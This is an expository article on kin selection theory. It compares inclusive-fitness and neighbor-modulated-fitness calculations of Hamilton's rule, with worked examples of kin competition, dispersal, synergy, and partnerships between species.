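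Individuals who are harmed by extra competition are especially easy to overlook. If the number of nesting sites is fixed, a chick that survives because of a helper's behavior may take a site that another bird would have had. That other bird is also a recipient of the behavior.

One prediction in Hamilton's 1964 paper depends on these overlooked recipients. He called a population viscous if its members tend to stay near their birthplace, so that neighbors are often relatives. He expected generous behavior to be most common in such populations. But relatives who stay close together also compete with one another. In 1992 Taylor showed that, in a simple model, this extra competition exactly cancels the advantage of helping relatives.

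For example, suppose a large population lives on patches with room for two breeding females each. Each female reproduces asexually, has 100 offspring, and dies. Half the offspring move to other patches, and none die on the way. All the offspring then on a patch compete for its two places. The probability that both winners were born on that patch is 1/4, and in that case they are sisters half the time. If we also count relatedness between their mothers, the relatedness between two females on a patch is 1/7.

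Now suppose a female gives up one offspring so that her neighbor can have ten more. Counting only these two females, the effect is 10/7 − 1 = +3/7, and selection seems to favor helping. But there are nine more offspring than before and no more places, so the equivalent of nine other offspring must lose theirs. Half of the extra offspring stay on the patch, where half of their competitors were also born, so a quarter of the displaced offspring are locals. About half of these locals are the helper's own daughters (relatedness 1) and half are her neighbor's (relatedness 1/7), which averages 4/7. The loss is therefore 9 × 1/4 × 4/7 = 9/7, and the complete sum is

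−1 + 10/7 − 9/7 = −6/7

Selection acts against helping. A larger benefit would not change this, because every offspring added to the neighbor's brood displaces others that are, on average, just as closely related to the helper.

The cancellation depends on where the extra offspring go. *Choosy dispersal promotes the evolution of altruism* (2025) uses mathematical models and computer simulations to study dispersers that prefer less crowded areas. This preference greatly reduces the competition that altruism causes among kin, and therefore strongly promotes altruism in viscous populations. In the example above, if all the displaced offspring were unrelated to the helper, the sum would return to +3/7.

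### Scott and Wild's method

In 2023, Scott and Wild published a systematic procedure that includes the displaced individuals from the start. It relies on total reproductive value being fixed. Individuals' shares of future ancestry add up to 100 percent, so one share can grow only if others shrink. Scott and Wild compare this to dividing a pizza among people according to how hungry they are.

The immediate changes that a behavior makes to the actor's and recipient's shares are primary deviations. The compensating changes in their competitors' shares are secondary deviations. Let i be the actor, j the recipient and k the individual whose share changes to compensate, who may be an average member of some group. Let δ_i and δ_j be the proportional changes in the shares of i and j. R_ij is the probability that a gene drawn at random from i and one drawn from j descend from the same ancestral copy.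 In an organism with one copy of each gene, R_ii = 1. The two effects are then

primary effect = R_ii δ_i + R_ij δ_j

secondary effect = −R_ik (δ_i + δ_j)

The second line has a minus sign because competitors lose whatever the actor and recipient gain between them. Adding the two lines and rearranging gives

(R_ii − R_ik)(δ_i + r δ_j), where r = (R_ij − R_ik) / (R_ii − R_ik)

The first factor is positive if the actor is more closely related to itself than to k, so the sign of δ_i + rδ_j determines whether selection favors the behavior. Scott and Wild call this expression the inclusive-fitness effect. Requiring it to be positive gives Hamilton's rule, with relatedness measured relative to the competitors. On the two-female patches, R_ij and R_ik are both 1/7, so r is zero and the inclusive-fitness effect is just the actor's loss of fitness from helping.

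Queller's *Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) showed that Hamilton's rule holds in viscous populations if biologists measure relatedness against the local competitive neighborhood. Grafen and Archetti came to a similar conclusion in 2008, when they introduced what they called compensated relatednesses.

Scott and Wild illustrate the method with three people, Alice, Bob and Carol, who start with equal shares. Alice's behavior increases her own share by 60 percent of a normal share and reduces Bob's by 80 percent. Together they lose 20 percent, which goes to Carol. The inclusive-fitness effect is 0.6 − 0.8r, so selection favors Alice's behavior if r is below 0.75. (The changes are large to make the picture clear. The method itself assumes very small ones.)

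Carol's relatedness to Alice changes the result even though Alice's behavior affects Carol only through compensation. Suppose R is 0.8 between Alice and Bob. If Carol is unrelated to Alice, r is also 0.8 and the effect is −0.04. If R between Alice and Carol is 0.5, r falls to (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6 and the effect is +0.12. The effect is now positive because Carol, who is Alice's relative, gains part of what Bob loses.

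When a population has different classes, compensation takes place within each class. In another of Scott and Wild's examples, Alice and Bob form a class with three quarters of the total, and Carol and Dave form a class with the remaining quarter. Each individual's normal share is therefore 0.375 in the first class and 0.125 in the second. Alice increases her own share by 40 percent, which reduces Bob's by the same amount, and increases Dave's share by 50 percent, which reduces Carol's by the same amount. The inclusive fitness effect is 0.375 × 0.4 + r × 0.125 × 0.5, or 0.15 + 0.0625r.

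To apply the method, a biologist first describes the normal life cycle, including who competes with whom and when individuals move. The biologist then identifies when the behavior first changes someone's prospects, and by how much. Next, the biologist finds every later point at which the affected individuals compete, and works out how closely their competitors are related to the actor. If the behavior affects different individuals at different times, each effect is offset by changes in the prospects of its own set of competitors.

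Scott and Wild's method requires no calculus and no complete fitness function, but they do not prove that it always gives the same results as population genetics. They recommend checking each answer against a Taylor–Frank model, since a disagreement would mean that the biologist had made a mistake in one of the two.

### Dispersal from the actor's side

Wild and West work through a dispersal problem that is almost the same as Taylor and Frank's second example. Here z is the probability that an offspring leaves its birthplace, and μ is the fraction of dispersers that die on the way. Suppose one offspring that would have stayed leaves instead. We can then list everyone this affects.

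The offspring itself loses a fraction μ of its expected success. Its departure also leaves more room for the other competitors at home. A fraction (1 − z) / (1 − μz) of them were born there, with average relatedness r to the one that left, and the rest are unrelated immigrants. If it survives, it takes room from competitors in another group, but they are unrelated to it too. Selection therefore favors more dispersal when

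r(1 − z) / (1 − μz) > μ

Replacing the inequality with an equals sign and solving for z gives z* = (r − μ) / (r − μ²), which is Taylor and Frank's formula with μ in place of c. The calculation still includes the average amount of competition, as the term 1 − μz. Wild and West remove only the extra room that the actor gains when its relatives, who tend to share its allele, also leave more often than average.

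### Longer lists

In some cooperatively breeding birds, individuals whose own brood has failed help a related neighbor instead, which biologists call redirected helping. *Selective advantage of redirected helping in a viscous population* (2024) uses inclusive fitness models to examine when this behavior can evolve if helpers compete with their relatives. It finds that selection can always favor redirected helping if the fitness cost is low enough. Contrary to earlier work, it also finds that selection can favor help that improves the recipient's survival more strongly than help that improves its fecundity. *Evolution of redirected help with stepping-stone dispersal* (Flatrès and Wild, 2025) examines the same behavior in a population with a different dispersal pattern.

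Competition may also extend over several breeding seasons. Rodrigues and Riehl (2025), in *The evolution of cooperative breeding in family groups*, model mothers in a habitat where every territory is occupied. A fraction z of each brood waits a season before trying to breed, and the rest try immediately. In the simplest version, offspring that wait have no effect on their mother's survival or fecundity, and waiting doesn't make their own dispersal safer.

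If a mother has one more offspring wait until next season, there is one fewer competitor this season and one more next season. The space freed this season goes partly to offspring born this season and partly to those that waited from last season. Next season, the extra competitor displaces some offspring born that season and some others that waited from this one. Let z be the fraction of each brood that waits, R the mother's average relatedness to local offspring born this season, and r′ her lower average relatedness to those born the season before or after. Her average relatedness is (1 − z)R + zr′ to the local offspring that gain and (1 − z)r′ + zR to those that lose. These are equal when z is one half, so mothers should have half of each brood wait, regardless of their fecundity or survival, the number of mothers in the group, or the rate and cost of dispersal.

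If the waiting offspring also reduce the breeders' fecundity, the list must include the drop in offspring born next season and the room this leaves for others in that season and the one after. Rodrigues and Riehl derived the list by building their model from the recipient's side and then rearranging the result into effects caused by the mother.

### Misreading a recipient-centered model

Scott and Wild think this common practice of calculating from one side and interpreting from the other leads to mistakes. Modelers rarely justify the change of viewpoint, and rearranging the formula to match isn't always simple. Without that rearrangement, the reason for the behavior may remain hidden. In a model of altruism, the puzzle is why an actor would reduce its own fitness to help another, but a formula centered on the recipient emphasizes the benefit of receiving help, which is easy to understand.

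A benefit in the recipient-centered formula can be mistaken for the total benefit that one actor provides. *Transmission of social status drives cooperation and offspring philopatry*, a 2023 paper that models groups with high- and low-status breeders, defines the neighbor-modulated benefit as the effect of all the actors of one status on a single recipient, and the inclusive-fitness benefit as the effect of a single actor on all the recipients. Suppose one dominant animal gives up 0.8 offspring to give each of four subordinates an extra 0.5. The neighbor-modulated benefit is 0.5, but the inclusive-fitness benefit is 2. If r is one half and offspring of both ranks have equal reproductive value, putting 0.5 into Hamilton's rule gives 0.25 − 0.8 = −0.55, which wrongly suggests that selection opposes helping. Using the inclusive-fitness benefit of 2 gives the correct result, 1 − 0.8 = +0.2, so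 selection favors helping.

Scott and Wild also warn against using the two terms of their formula to decide whether a behavior is altruistic or selfish. The terms include only the primary changes, and the actor's own offspring may be among those that lose through compensation. On the two-female patches, the helper gives up one offspring at first, then loses the equivalent of 9 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1.125 more because her daughters face extra competition, for a total loss of 2.125. Her neighbor's gain falls from 10 to 8.875 for the same reason, and families from other patches lose the remaining 6.75.

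## Why do the two calculations usually give the same answer?

Both calculations add up the same effects, as the table for the three sisters showed for one family, so theorists can calculate from the recipient's side and interpret the result from the actor's side. But selection depends on averages over a whole population, and the two calculations define relatedness with slightly different formulas. A proof that they agree has to account for both.

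### One list of effects, sorted in two ways

Taylor and colleagues break social life down into interactions that each have one actor and one recipient. The actor matters for its behavior, which causes the effect, and the recipient matters for its genes, because a gain or loss of offspring changes an allele's frequency only through the genes of the individual that gains or loses them.

Suppose everyone normally behaves at level P̂ and carriers of an allele behave slightly differently. Let P_k be the behavior of the kth actor that affects a given individual, who also counts as one of the actors. For small deviations, as in the earlier derivation with two behaviors, the individual's fitness is approximately

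W ≈ Ŵ + Σ_k w_k (P_k − P̂)

where Ŵ is normal fitness and w_k is the change in fitness per unit of change in actor k's behavior. Putting this into the Price equation gives

ΔḠ ≈ (1/W̄) Σ_k w_k Cov(G, P_k)

Dividing by Cov(G, P), where P is the individual's own behavior, again leaves the sign unchanged and gives the Taylor–Frank expression, now for any number of actors:

recipient-centered sum = Σ_k w_k R_k, where R_k = Cov(G, P_k) / Cov(G, P)

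The actor-centered calculation follows one individual with behavior P and lists the recipients it affects, whose genes are G_k:

actor-centered sum = Σ_k w_k R_k, where R_k = Cov(G_k, P) / Cov(G, P)

The effects w_k are the same in both sums. If many birds perch in a ring and each calls to warn the bird on its right, bird 3 receives from bird 2 the same kind of effect that it has on bird 4. A list of effects received therefore has the same entries as a list of effects caused.

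The two formulas for relatedness are also the same. In the recipient-centered formula, the covariance pairs bird 3's gene with bird 2's behavior, bird 4's gene with bird 3's behavior, and so on around the ring. In the actor-centered formula, it pairs bird 2's behavior with bird 3's gene, bird 3's behavior with bird 4's gene, and so on. These are the same pairs, so both formulas reduce to

R = Cov(recipient's gene, actor's behavior) / Cov(gene, behavior in the same individual)

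The two sums are equal because they add the same effects with the same weights. Taylor and colleagues call this step re-indexing because it changes only the labels used to sort the interactions. They trace the recipient-centered formula to a 1978 paper by Orlove and Wood, and the actor-centered one to a 1980 paper by Michod and Hamilton. Many later authors compared the two formulas without noticing that each comes from a different way of counting fitness.

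### Hamilton's argument from 1970

Hamilton claimed in 1964 that either quantity gives the direction of selection, but he published a formal argument only in 1970, after Price showed him the covariance equation. In a passage that Frank quotes, Hamilton wrote that kinship allows "a statistical reassociation" of fitness effects with the individuals that cause them. Birch reconstructs the argument line by line and finds two unstated assumptions.

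As in the table of effects, let s_ij be the effect of actor j on recipient i, and let a_i be the recipient's baseline. The recipient's number of offspring is

W_i = a_i + Σ_j s_ij + e_i

where e_i is whatever remains after we add up the separate effects. Additivity enters the argument at this line, because both measures of fitness leave out e_i. This is harmless if e_i is zero for everyone, which Birch calls strong additivity. It is also harmless under weak additivity, where e_i is not always zero but has no correlation with the alleles in question. Birch thinks strong additivity often fails in nature, for example when several animals do a job together and no share of the result belongs to any one of them. Biologists can often recognize such cases, but it is harder to find out whether the deviations are correlated with genes.

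Next, let q_i be the frequency of the allele within individual i, and q̄ its average in a population of N individuals. The baselines contribute the same covariance to both calculations, so only the social effects need comparing. On the recipient's side, their contribution is

Cov(Σ_j s_ij, q_i) = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j s_ij (q_i − q̄)

Each effect has a weight that depends on the recipient's genes. To credit the effects to the actors, Hamilton predicted the recipient's genes from the actor's:

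q_i − q̄ = r_ij (q_j − q̄) + ε_ij

Here r_ij is relatedness, the slope of the prediction, and ε_ij is the prediction error. Substituting this into the previous line and dropping the errors gives

(1/N) Σ_j (q_j − q̄) Σ_i r_ij s_ij = Cov(Σ_i r_ij s_ij, q_j)

The right side is the covariance between the actor's genes and its relatedness-weighted effects, which is what the inclusive fitness calculation uses. Dropping the errors depends on the second assumption, actor's control, which requires that a recipient's genes predict the social effects it receives only through their correlation with the actors' genes. This assumption fails if, for example, carriers of a gene make better use of the help they receive than non-carriers do.

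The first worked example shows how the substitution works. Helpers made up 20 percent of the population, relatedness was 0.5, and helping lowered the helper's fitness by 1 and raised its partner's by 3. Helpers received 60 percent of the help and were 0.8 above the population's average allele frequency. Non-helpers received the other 40 percent and were 0.2 below the average. On average, recipients of help were therefore 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.4 above the population average. The actor-centered calculation gets the same figure by multiplying the helper's own deviation of 0.8 by the relatedness of 0.5. In both calculations, the benefits contribute 0.2 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.24 to the covariance. The helpers' losses subtract 0.2 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.16, which leaves the 0.08 found earlier.

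The 0.4 is an average over recipients, and no individual recipient is exactly that far above the population average. Using this average works because help adds 3 offspring whoever receives it. If help added more offspring for helpers than for non-helpers, recipients with the largest deviations would benefit most, and using the average would underestimate the effect.

Either sum predicts the real change in allele frequency only if additivity holds, and the two sums equal each other only if actor's control holds. In Taylor and colleagues' proof, the small deviations satisfy both assumptions by making fitness approximately a sum and making each slope w_k the same for all recipients, whatever genes they carry. Alan Grafen published a more general proof in 2006 that allows for uncertainty and for actors in several social roles. Birch notes that Grafen relies on the same two assumptions but states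 them explicitly.

The equivalence has never been universally accepted. Maynard Smith wrote in 1983 that neighbor-modulated fitness was the exact method and inclusive fitness the more intuitive one, but he preferred inclusive fitness because it was easier to apply. Hamilton's argument implies that inclusive fitness is just as accurate when both assumptions hold.

### Cooperation between patchmates

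Taylor and colleagues test the equivalence on a case that is easy to get wrong because cooperation increases competition among relatives. Each patch of habitat has n asexual breeders, which have one copy of each gene and produce many offspring. Before the offspring disperse, each may cooperate with a random patchmate, which lowers its own fitness by c and raises the patchmate's by b. Both b and c are small compared with the normal fitness of 1. A fraction d of the offspring then move to distant patches, an equal number of immigrants arrive, and everyone on the patch competes for the n breeding places.

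On the actor's side, the list has three entries. The actor loses c. Its partner gains b, which has a weight of R, the relatedness between offspring born on the same patch. Since the number of places is fixed, competitors lose b − c. The extra offspring stay on the patch with probability 1 − d, and a fraction 1 − d of the competitors they meet there were born on it too. All the other competitors are unrelated to the actor. The actor's average relatedness to the displaced individuals is therefore (1 − d)²R, and the inclusive fitness effect is

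−c + bR − (b − c) × [(1 − d)²R]

On the recipient's side, let y be an individual's own probability of cooperating and z the average probability among the offspring born on its patch. Cooperation makes these offspring more successful, so after dispersal competition on the patch is 1 + z(b − c)(1 − d) times its normal level. The individual avoids this extra competition if it leaves and faces it if it stays:

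W = d(1 − cy + bz) + (1 − d)(1 − cy + bz) / (1 + z(b − c)(1 − d))

When b and c are small, this is approximately

W ≈ 1 − cy + [b − (b − c)(1 − d)²] z

Adding the slope for y to R times the slope for z gives

−c + [b − (b − c)(1 − d)²] × R

This is the same formula with the brackets in a different place. In the actor's version, (1 − d)² is part of a relatedness, because it determines how closely the actor is related to the individuals it displaces. In the recipient's version, it is part of a fitness effect. One factor of 1 − d is the recipient's chance of staying at home, and the other is the share of its patchmates' extra success that stays there to compete with it. Taylor and colleagues admit that working out who is displaced can be tricky, and use the recipient-centered calculation to check their reasoning.

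The formula is not yet a prediction, because R also depends on dispersal. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, finds R by going back one generation. Two random offspring born on the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/n. Otherwise they have different mothers, who were both born on the patch with probability (1 − d)². In that case the mothers are themselves two offspring born on one patch, so the relatedness between them is again R. Once R has stopped changing from one generation to the next,

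R = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n)(1 − d)²R

Multiplying by n and rearranging gives

n[R − (1 − d)²R] = 1 − (1 − d)²R

The condition for cooperation to spread can be arranged in a similar way:

b[R − (1 − d)²R] > c[1 − (1 − d)²R]

The right-hand bracket is n times the left-hand one, by the line above them, so cooperation spreads when b > nc at any dispersal rate above zero. The following numbers are for two breeders per patch.

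| Fraction dispersing, d | Relatedness to partner, R | Relatedness to the displaced, (1 − d)²R | Total effect | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50b − c | b > 2c |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.43b − 0.86c | b > 2c |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.16b − 0.32c | b > 2c |

When fewer offspring disperse, partners are more closely related, but so are the competitors they displace. This weakens selection for cooperation without changing the threshold at which cooperation is favored. If b is three times c, selection for cooperation is about a third as strong when a tenth of the offspring disperse as when all of them do.

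In the earlier example of two-female patches, breeders helped each other after dispersal had mixed the families, and no benefit was large enough for selection to favor help. Here, with the same patch size and dispersal rate, the offspring help each other before they disperse. Relatedness is 4/7 between partners but only 1/7 between the actor and the individuals it displaces. Taylor concludes that the threshold depends on when in the life cycle individuals help each other, not on the amount of overall mixing. Selection favors help most easily just before dispersal.

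The canceling of d depends on this life cycle, in which individuals disperse alone. Gardner and West's *Demography, altruism, and the benefits of budding* models populations in which individuals disperse in groups, which reduces local competition without making social partners less closely related.

In 2010 Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson argued in *Nature* that Hamilton's rule almost never holds. Rousset and Lion reply in *Much ado about nothing* that the critics' b and c measured only immediate gains and losses, such as the number of juveniles produced, whereas the rule requires the effects over a full life cycle. In the patch example, b and c are also immediate effects. If we put them straight into Rb > c, with two breeders per patch and a dispersal rate d of 0.1, cooperation seems to spread when b is more than 1.19 times c, but the correct figure is 2. The rule gives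 the correct figure if we replace b with the benefit that remains after competition, b − (b − c)(1 − d)².

### Juveniles that help adults

The agreement is harder to see when actors and recipients belong to different classes. In Taylor and colleagues' example, a juvenile has a 1/20 chance of becoming a breeding adult by the next year and otherwise dies. An adult adds ten juveniles to the next year's population and has a 1/2 chance of surviving to breed again. The population is stable with ten juveniles for every adult. An adult's reproductive value is 20 times a juvenile's because only one in 20 juveniles becomes an adult.

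Now suppose an allele makes juveniles help a neighboring adult. Helping reduces the juvenile's fitness by a proportion c and increases the adult's by a proportion b. Let v be a juvenile's reproductive value and R its relatedness to the adult. Each juvenile helps one adult, so the actor-centered sum is

−vc + 20v × bR = v(20bR − c)

The recipient-centered sum has to include recipients in proportion to their numbers, which means ten juveniles for each adult. Each juvenile loses vc by its own helping. The adult receives help from ten juveniles on average, so its gain is ten times larger than the gain from one of them:

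10 × (−vc) + 1 × (10 × 20v × bR) = 10v(20bR − c)

This is ten times the actor-centered sum, because it covers the behavior of ten juveniles instead of one. The two sums have the same sign, so helping spreads under both calculations when 20bR > c. If R is 1/4, a juvenile that gives up 10 percent of its fitness must raise the adult's fitness by more than 2 percent for helping to spread.

The recipient-centered calculation goes wrong if the biologist forgets how many actors help each adult. Counting one helper per adult instead of ten would give the condition 2bR > c, which makes the required benefit ten times too large. The actor-centered calculation avoids this error because it follows a single juvenile.

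With classes, we also have to decide what counts as a change in allele frequency. Suppose a neutral allele, one with no effect on fitness, is present in all the adults and none of the juveniles. Its frequency in the population is 1/11, or 9 percent. A year later, all the juveniles carry it, because their parents did, and so do the half of the adults that survived from the year before. The allele's frequency has risen to 95 percent without any selection.

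Taylor and colleagues therefore weight the frequency in each class by the reproductive value of the class, which is 1/3 for all the juveniles together and 2/3 for the adults. The weighted frequency is 2/3 in the first year and 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 in the second. A neutral allele's weighted frequency stays the same however the allele is distributed among the classes, so any expected change in the weighted frequency must come from selection. The two calculations give the same direction for that change.

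### Where weak selection is needed

Taylor and colleagues' argument relies on weak selection in two places. One is where it approximates fitness as a sum of separate effects. If fitness is exactly such a sum, the effects can be any size. In the population of helpers, for example, the cost was a quarter of the baseline and the benefit three quarters, yet the two calculations agreed exactly.

However, weak selection does not guarantee additivity. Grafen (2007) finds that it ensures additivity in one model of cooperation on a network but notes that it does not in some games. Under Rousset and Lion's definition, selection can be weak because a mutant behaves only slightly differently from everyone else, or because payoffs are small even though the mutant behaves very differently. Effects that depend on two individuals' deviations together become negligible in the first case, but not necessarily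 in the second. Suppose helping reduces the helper's payoff by 1 and increases the recipient's by 3, and two helpers who meet each get a bonus of 1. Dividing all the payoffs by 100 makes selection weak, but the bonus is still a third of the benefit to the recipient.

The other place is the calculation of relatedness. R is correct even under strong selection if it is calculated as a ratio of covariances in the actual population. But biologists usually calculate it from shared ancestry, as in Taylor's recursion, and this method is strictly valid only for an allele that selection does not affect. Hamilton saw the problem in 1964. The chance that a given parent carries a gene picked from its offspring is always one half, but he thought that later descendants should carry a steadily spreading gene more often than the usual fractions imply. He could not work out the size of the error in general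 and relied on selection being slow. Both calculations use the same R, so this kind of error affects them equally and comparing them will not reveal it.

Hamilton's rule also has a version that does not assume weak selection. In *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, Birch and Okasha (2015) distinguish a general version, which is always true, from an approximate version that assumes weak selection and a special version that needs other restrictive assumptions. The general version defines cost and benefit as regression slopes in the actual population, so it covers non-additive fitness effects. According to Rousset and Lion, these slopes can usually be found only by numerical calculation, and behavioral biologists generally need a broad approximation for the direction of selection, not an exact result for one particular set of alleles.

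### What the two calculations agree about

The two calculations give the same answer about whether an allele becomes more or less common. They also give the same candidates for an evolutionarily stable strategy, because the two sums are zero at the same trait values. Under Birch's assumptions, the covariances are equal in size as well as sign, so dividing either one by the average number of offspring gives the same rate of change.

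They need not agree about any individual, as the three sisters' totals showed, because the proofs only compare sums over the whole population.

Population averages can differ too, because average inclusive fitness leaves out the diluting effect. Hamilton pointed out that the environment usually forces the average number of offspring toward one per individual, which keeps the population size constant, but does not force average inclusive fitness toward one. In the helpers' population, average neighbor-modulated fitness is 4.4 and average inclusive fitness is 4.1. If crowding reduced both by the same proportion until the population stopped growing, average neighbor-modulated fitness would be 1 and average inclusive fitness would be about 0.93.

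## When do the two calculations come apart?

The proof that the two calculations agree assumes additivity and actor's control, and either can fail in nature. Rubin (2018), in *The Debate over Inclusive Fitness as a Debate over Methodologies*, notes that neighbor-modulated fitness needs only additivity, while inclusive fitness needs both. The inclusive fitness calculation therefore fails in more situations. In some, a biologist can still calculate it but gets the wrong answer, and in others it is unclear what to include in the sum.

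### An alarm call that exposes the caller

Birch illustrates the failure of actor's control with a gene that causes birds to give alarm calls. A call reveals the caller's position to predators, so callers benefit less from their neighbors' warnings than silent birds do. The gene therefore affects both how much a bird helps its neighbors and how much it benefits from their help.

Take the population from the first worked example, with pairs of birds, a baseline of 4 offspring, relatedness of 0.5 and the allele in 20 percent of the population. Calling costs the caller 1 offspring. A warning gives a silent partner 4 more offspring, but gives a partner that also calls only 2 more. As before, a caller's partner calls with probability 0.6 and a silent bird's partner with probability 0.1. The neighbor-modulated fitnesses are

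callers: 4 − 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.2

silent birds: 4 + 0.1 × 4 = 4.4

Selection acts against calling. On the actor's side, a caller's warnings give its partner 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.8 more offspring on average. With the usual weight of 0.5, the inclusive fitnesses are

callers: 4 − 1 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 4.4

silent birds: 4.0

This sum wrongly predicts that calling will spread because it weights the benefit by 0.5, the caller's relatedness to the birds that hear the warnings, and those birds do not benefit equally. Callers are 60 percent of the hearers but get only 1.2 of the 2.8 extra offspring, or 43 percent. A weight of 2/7 would account for this, and −1 + 2/7 × 2.8 gives the correct difference of −0.2. However, the biologist would need to know how much each type of recipient benefits to find that weight, and it would change with the allele's frequency. If 60 percent of the birds in the population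 were callers, the weight would be 1/6.

The biologist could instead attribute the loss to the exposed bird. A caller loses 2 offspring through its own exposure whenever its partner also calls, so its average effect on itself is −1 − 0.6 × 2 = −2.2. Its effect on its partner is then the full 4, and the sum is −2.2 + 0.5 × 4 = −0.2, which is correct. But the exposure causes this loss only if the partner also calls, so the loss no longer has a single cause. If we follow Birch and treat the benefit of each warning as the effect of the bird that gave it, inclusive fitness is still defined here, but its prediction is wrong.

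### Offspring that need two helpers

Fitness effects are not additive when two cooperators produce something together that neither produces alone. Queller gives the example of two ant queens that start a nest together. If one dies before the first workers emerge, the other inherits her workers, an advantage that a queen nesting alone never has.

Queller shows that three numbers describe any game in which two individuals choose between the same two behaviors: the cost c of cooperating to the actor, the benefit b to its partner, and an extra effect d that each gets only if both cooperate. Two cooperators therefore each get −c + b + d. The extra effect can be negative; for the alarm callers, d is −2.

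Cooperation spreads when

rb − c + sd > 0, where s = Cov(G, PP′) / Cov(G, P)

Here G is the individual's gene, P is 1 if the individual cooperates and 0 if it does not, and P′ is the same for its partner, so PP′ is 1 only when both cooperate. Queller calls s the synergism coefficient. If all carriers cooperate and nobody else does, s is the probability that a cooperator's partner also cooperates, which is 0.6 in our population. This is higher than r because some partners share the allele by chance, and s rises as the allele becomes more common.

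Suppose c, b and d are all 1. Cooperators average 4 − 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.2 offspring and non-cooperators average 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.1, so cooperation spreads with an advantage of 0.1. The ordinary rule, rb − c, gives −0.5. Adding the synergy term, 0.6 × 1, gives the correct advantage of 0.1.

An actor-centered calculation has to credit each extra offspring to someone. In a pair of cooperators, each has one offspring that exists only because both cooperated. The result depends on which of these two offspring count toward a cooperator's inclusive fitness.

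| What a cooperator gets credit for | Actor-centered sum |
|---|---|
| Its own extra offspring | −0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = +0.1 |
| Its partner's extra offspring, weighted by 0.5 | −0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.2 |
| Half of each | −0.5 + 0.6 × 0.75 = −0.05 |
| All of both | −0.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 = +0.4 |

The last row credits the actor with both extra offspring, because both would disappear if it stopped cooperating. The same is true of its partner, so this method counts each extra offspring twice. Crediting cooperators with their own extra offspring gives the correct total of +0.1, and we could adopt that as a convention. We would get the same total by crediting them with their partner's extra offspring at a weight of 1, since a partner that gets the bonus must also carry the allele. The arithmetic therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these two assignments over the other.

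Biologists have used both conventions. According to Queller, they often count frequency-dependent effects as part of the actor's direct fitness, but usually count the effects of greenbeard genes as indirect fitness through the partner. A greenbeard gene gives its bearers a recognizable trait and makes them treat others with that trait differently. Queller also counts genes as greenbeards if their effects happen to benefit only other bearers. For example, some *Agrobacterium* carry a small ring of DNA that makes a plant grow a tumor and produce food that only bacteria with the same DNA can digest. Any benefit the tumor gives to all nearby bacteria belongs in b, and the benefit of the food belongs in d. Queller finds it odd that biologists treat frequency-dependent and greenbeard effects differently when they are so similar, and prefers to attribute d to the actor and partner together.

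Birch concludes that there is no principled way to decide whose inclusive fitness a joint effect promotes, so in these cases an individual has no definite inclusive fitness in Hamilton's sense. Hamilton's version of neighbor-modulated fitness fails too, because it also adds up effects that each come from one neighbor. But it is easier to repair because every extra offspring has a known parent, so the biologist only has to add a term for what the two cooperators do jointly. Larger groups may need more terms, for effects that depend on three or more individuals.

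### Partners from another species

A lichen is a partnership between an alga, which makes carbon compounds, and a fungus. Queller imagines that the fungus supplies nitrogen in return. Suppose an allele makes an alga produce one more unit of carbon, which leaves it with 1 fewer offspring. Algae with the allele get half a unit more nitrogen on average, and each extra unit of nitrogen gives an alga 3 more offspring. The allele spreads because its carriers have, on average, 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5 more offspring.

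The fungus is an actor here, since its behavior affects the alga's reproduction. But it has no algal genes, so its own reproduction cannot change the allele's frequency, and the calculation never counts it as a recipient.

Frank extended the recipient-centered method to such partners in 1997. In Taylor and colleagues' version of his approach, G and P are the gene and behavior of the individual whose fitness we are following, and P₁ is the behavior of its partner from the other species. Selection depends on the sign of

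(∂W/∂P) Cov(G, P) + (∂W/∂P₁) Cov(G, P₁)

Dividing by Cov(G, P) gives −1 + 3 × 0.5 for the lichen. The 0.5 takes the place of relatedness, although the partners share no relevant genes. It measures how well an alga's gene predicts the behavior of its fungus.

By contrast, an inclusive fitness calculation that counts the alga's cost and its help to the fungus gives the help a weight of zero, so the sum is −1. Frank traces the difference to a pathway that inclusive fitness leaves out. A recipient's genes may predict its partner's behavior because the partner has similar genes for the trait, or for some other reason. Inclusive fitness normally includes only the first kind of association, and the lichen has only the second. Frank later wrote that inclusive fitness has no meaning for altruism between species.

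Taylor and colleagues reply with the example of a host that cooperates with its parasite. The parasite responds by doing less damage, either by adjusting its behavior or, if its generations are short, by evolving. They treat this response as one of two ways in which the host affects its own fitness. The parasite's behavior P₁ becomes a function of the host's behavior P, and the chain rule gives

dW/dP = ∂W/∂P + (∂W/∂P₁)(dP₁/dP)

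The host is now the only actor and the only recipient, and its relatedness to itself is 1. With the lichen's numbers, the inclusive fitness effect is again −1 + 3 × 0.5 = +0.5. Taylor and colleagues consider this the simplest and most natural way to handle the problem.

Their solution works if the host's behavior causes the partner's response. Suppose instead that algae with the allele merely tend to live in places with generous fungi. An alga that produced less carbon would then get the same amount of nitrogen, so dP₁/dP is zero and the inclusive fitness effect is −1. The allele would still spread, because its bearers have better partners. Actor's control fails here, so the actor-centered calculation gets the direction of selection wrong. When the fungus does respond to the alga's behavior, the calculation is correct and the alga's inclusive fitness is well defined. We cannot calculate an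 inclusive fitness effect for the fungus in either case, because it has no version of the algal gene.

Queller accepts that counting the partner's response as part of the actor's direct effect gives the correct result, but he thinks doing so hides the social cause. He writes the response as a separate term, with a coefficient for how much the partner's behavior or fitness feeds back to the actor. For example, if healthier fungi supply algae with more nitrogen, a fungus's gain counts toward the alga's total to the extent that the gain raises the alga's own reproduction. He uses the same approach for cooperation, manipulation and partner choice.

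### A version of Hamilton's rule that always holds

The general version of Hamilton's rule, whose costs and benefits are regression slopes, needs neither additivity nor actor's control. Queller derived it in *A general model for kin selection* (1992), and Birch and Okasha show the steps. The biologist writes each individual's fitness as

W = α − cG + bG′ + ε

where G is the individual's gene, G′ is the average among its social partners, and ε is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The biologist then chooses α, c and b to make the squared errors as small as possible. This choice guarantees that ε has no correlation with G. Putting the equation into the Price equation therefore leaves (rb − c) Var(G), and the allele spreads exactly when rb > c.

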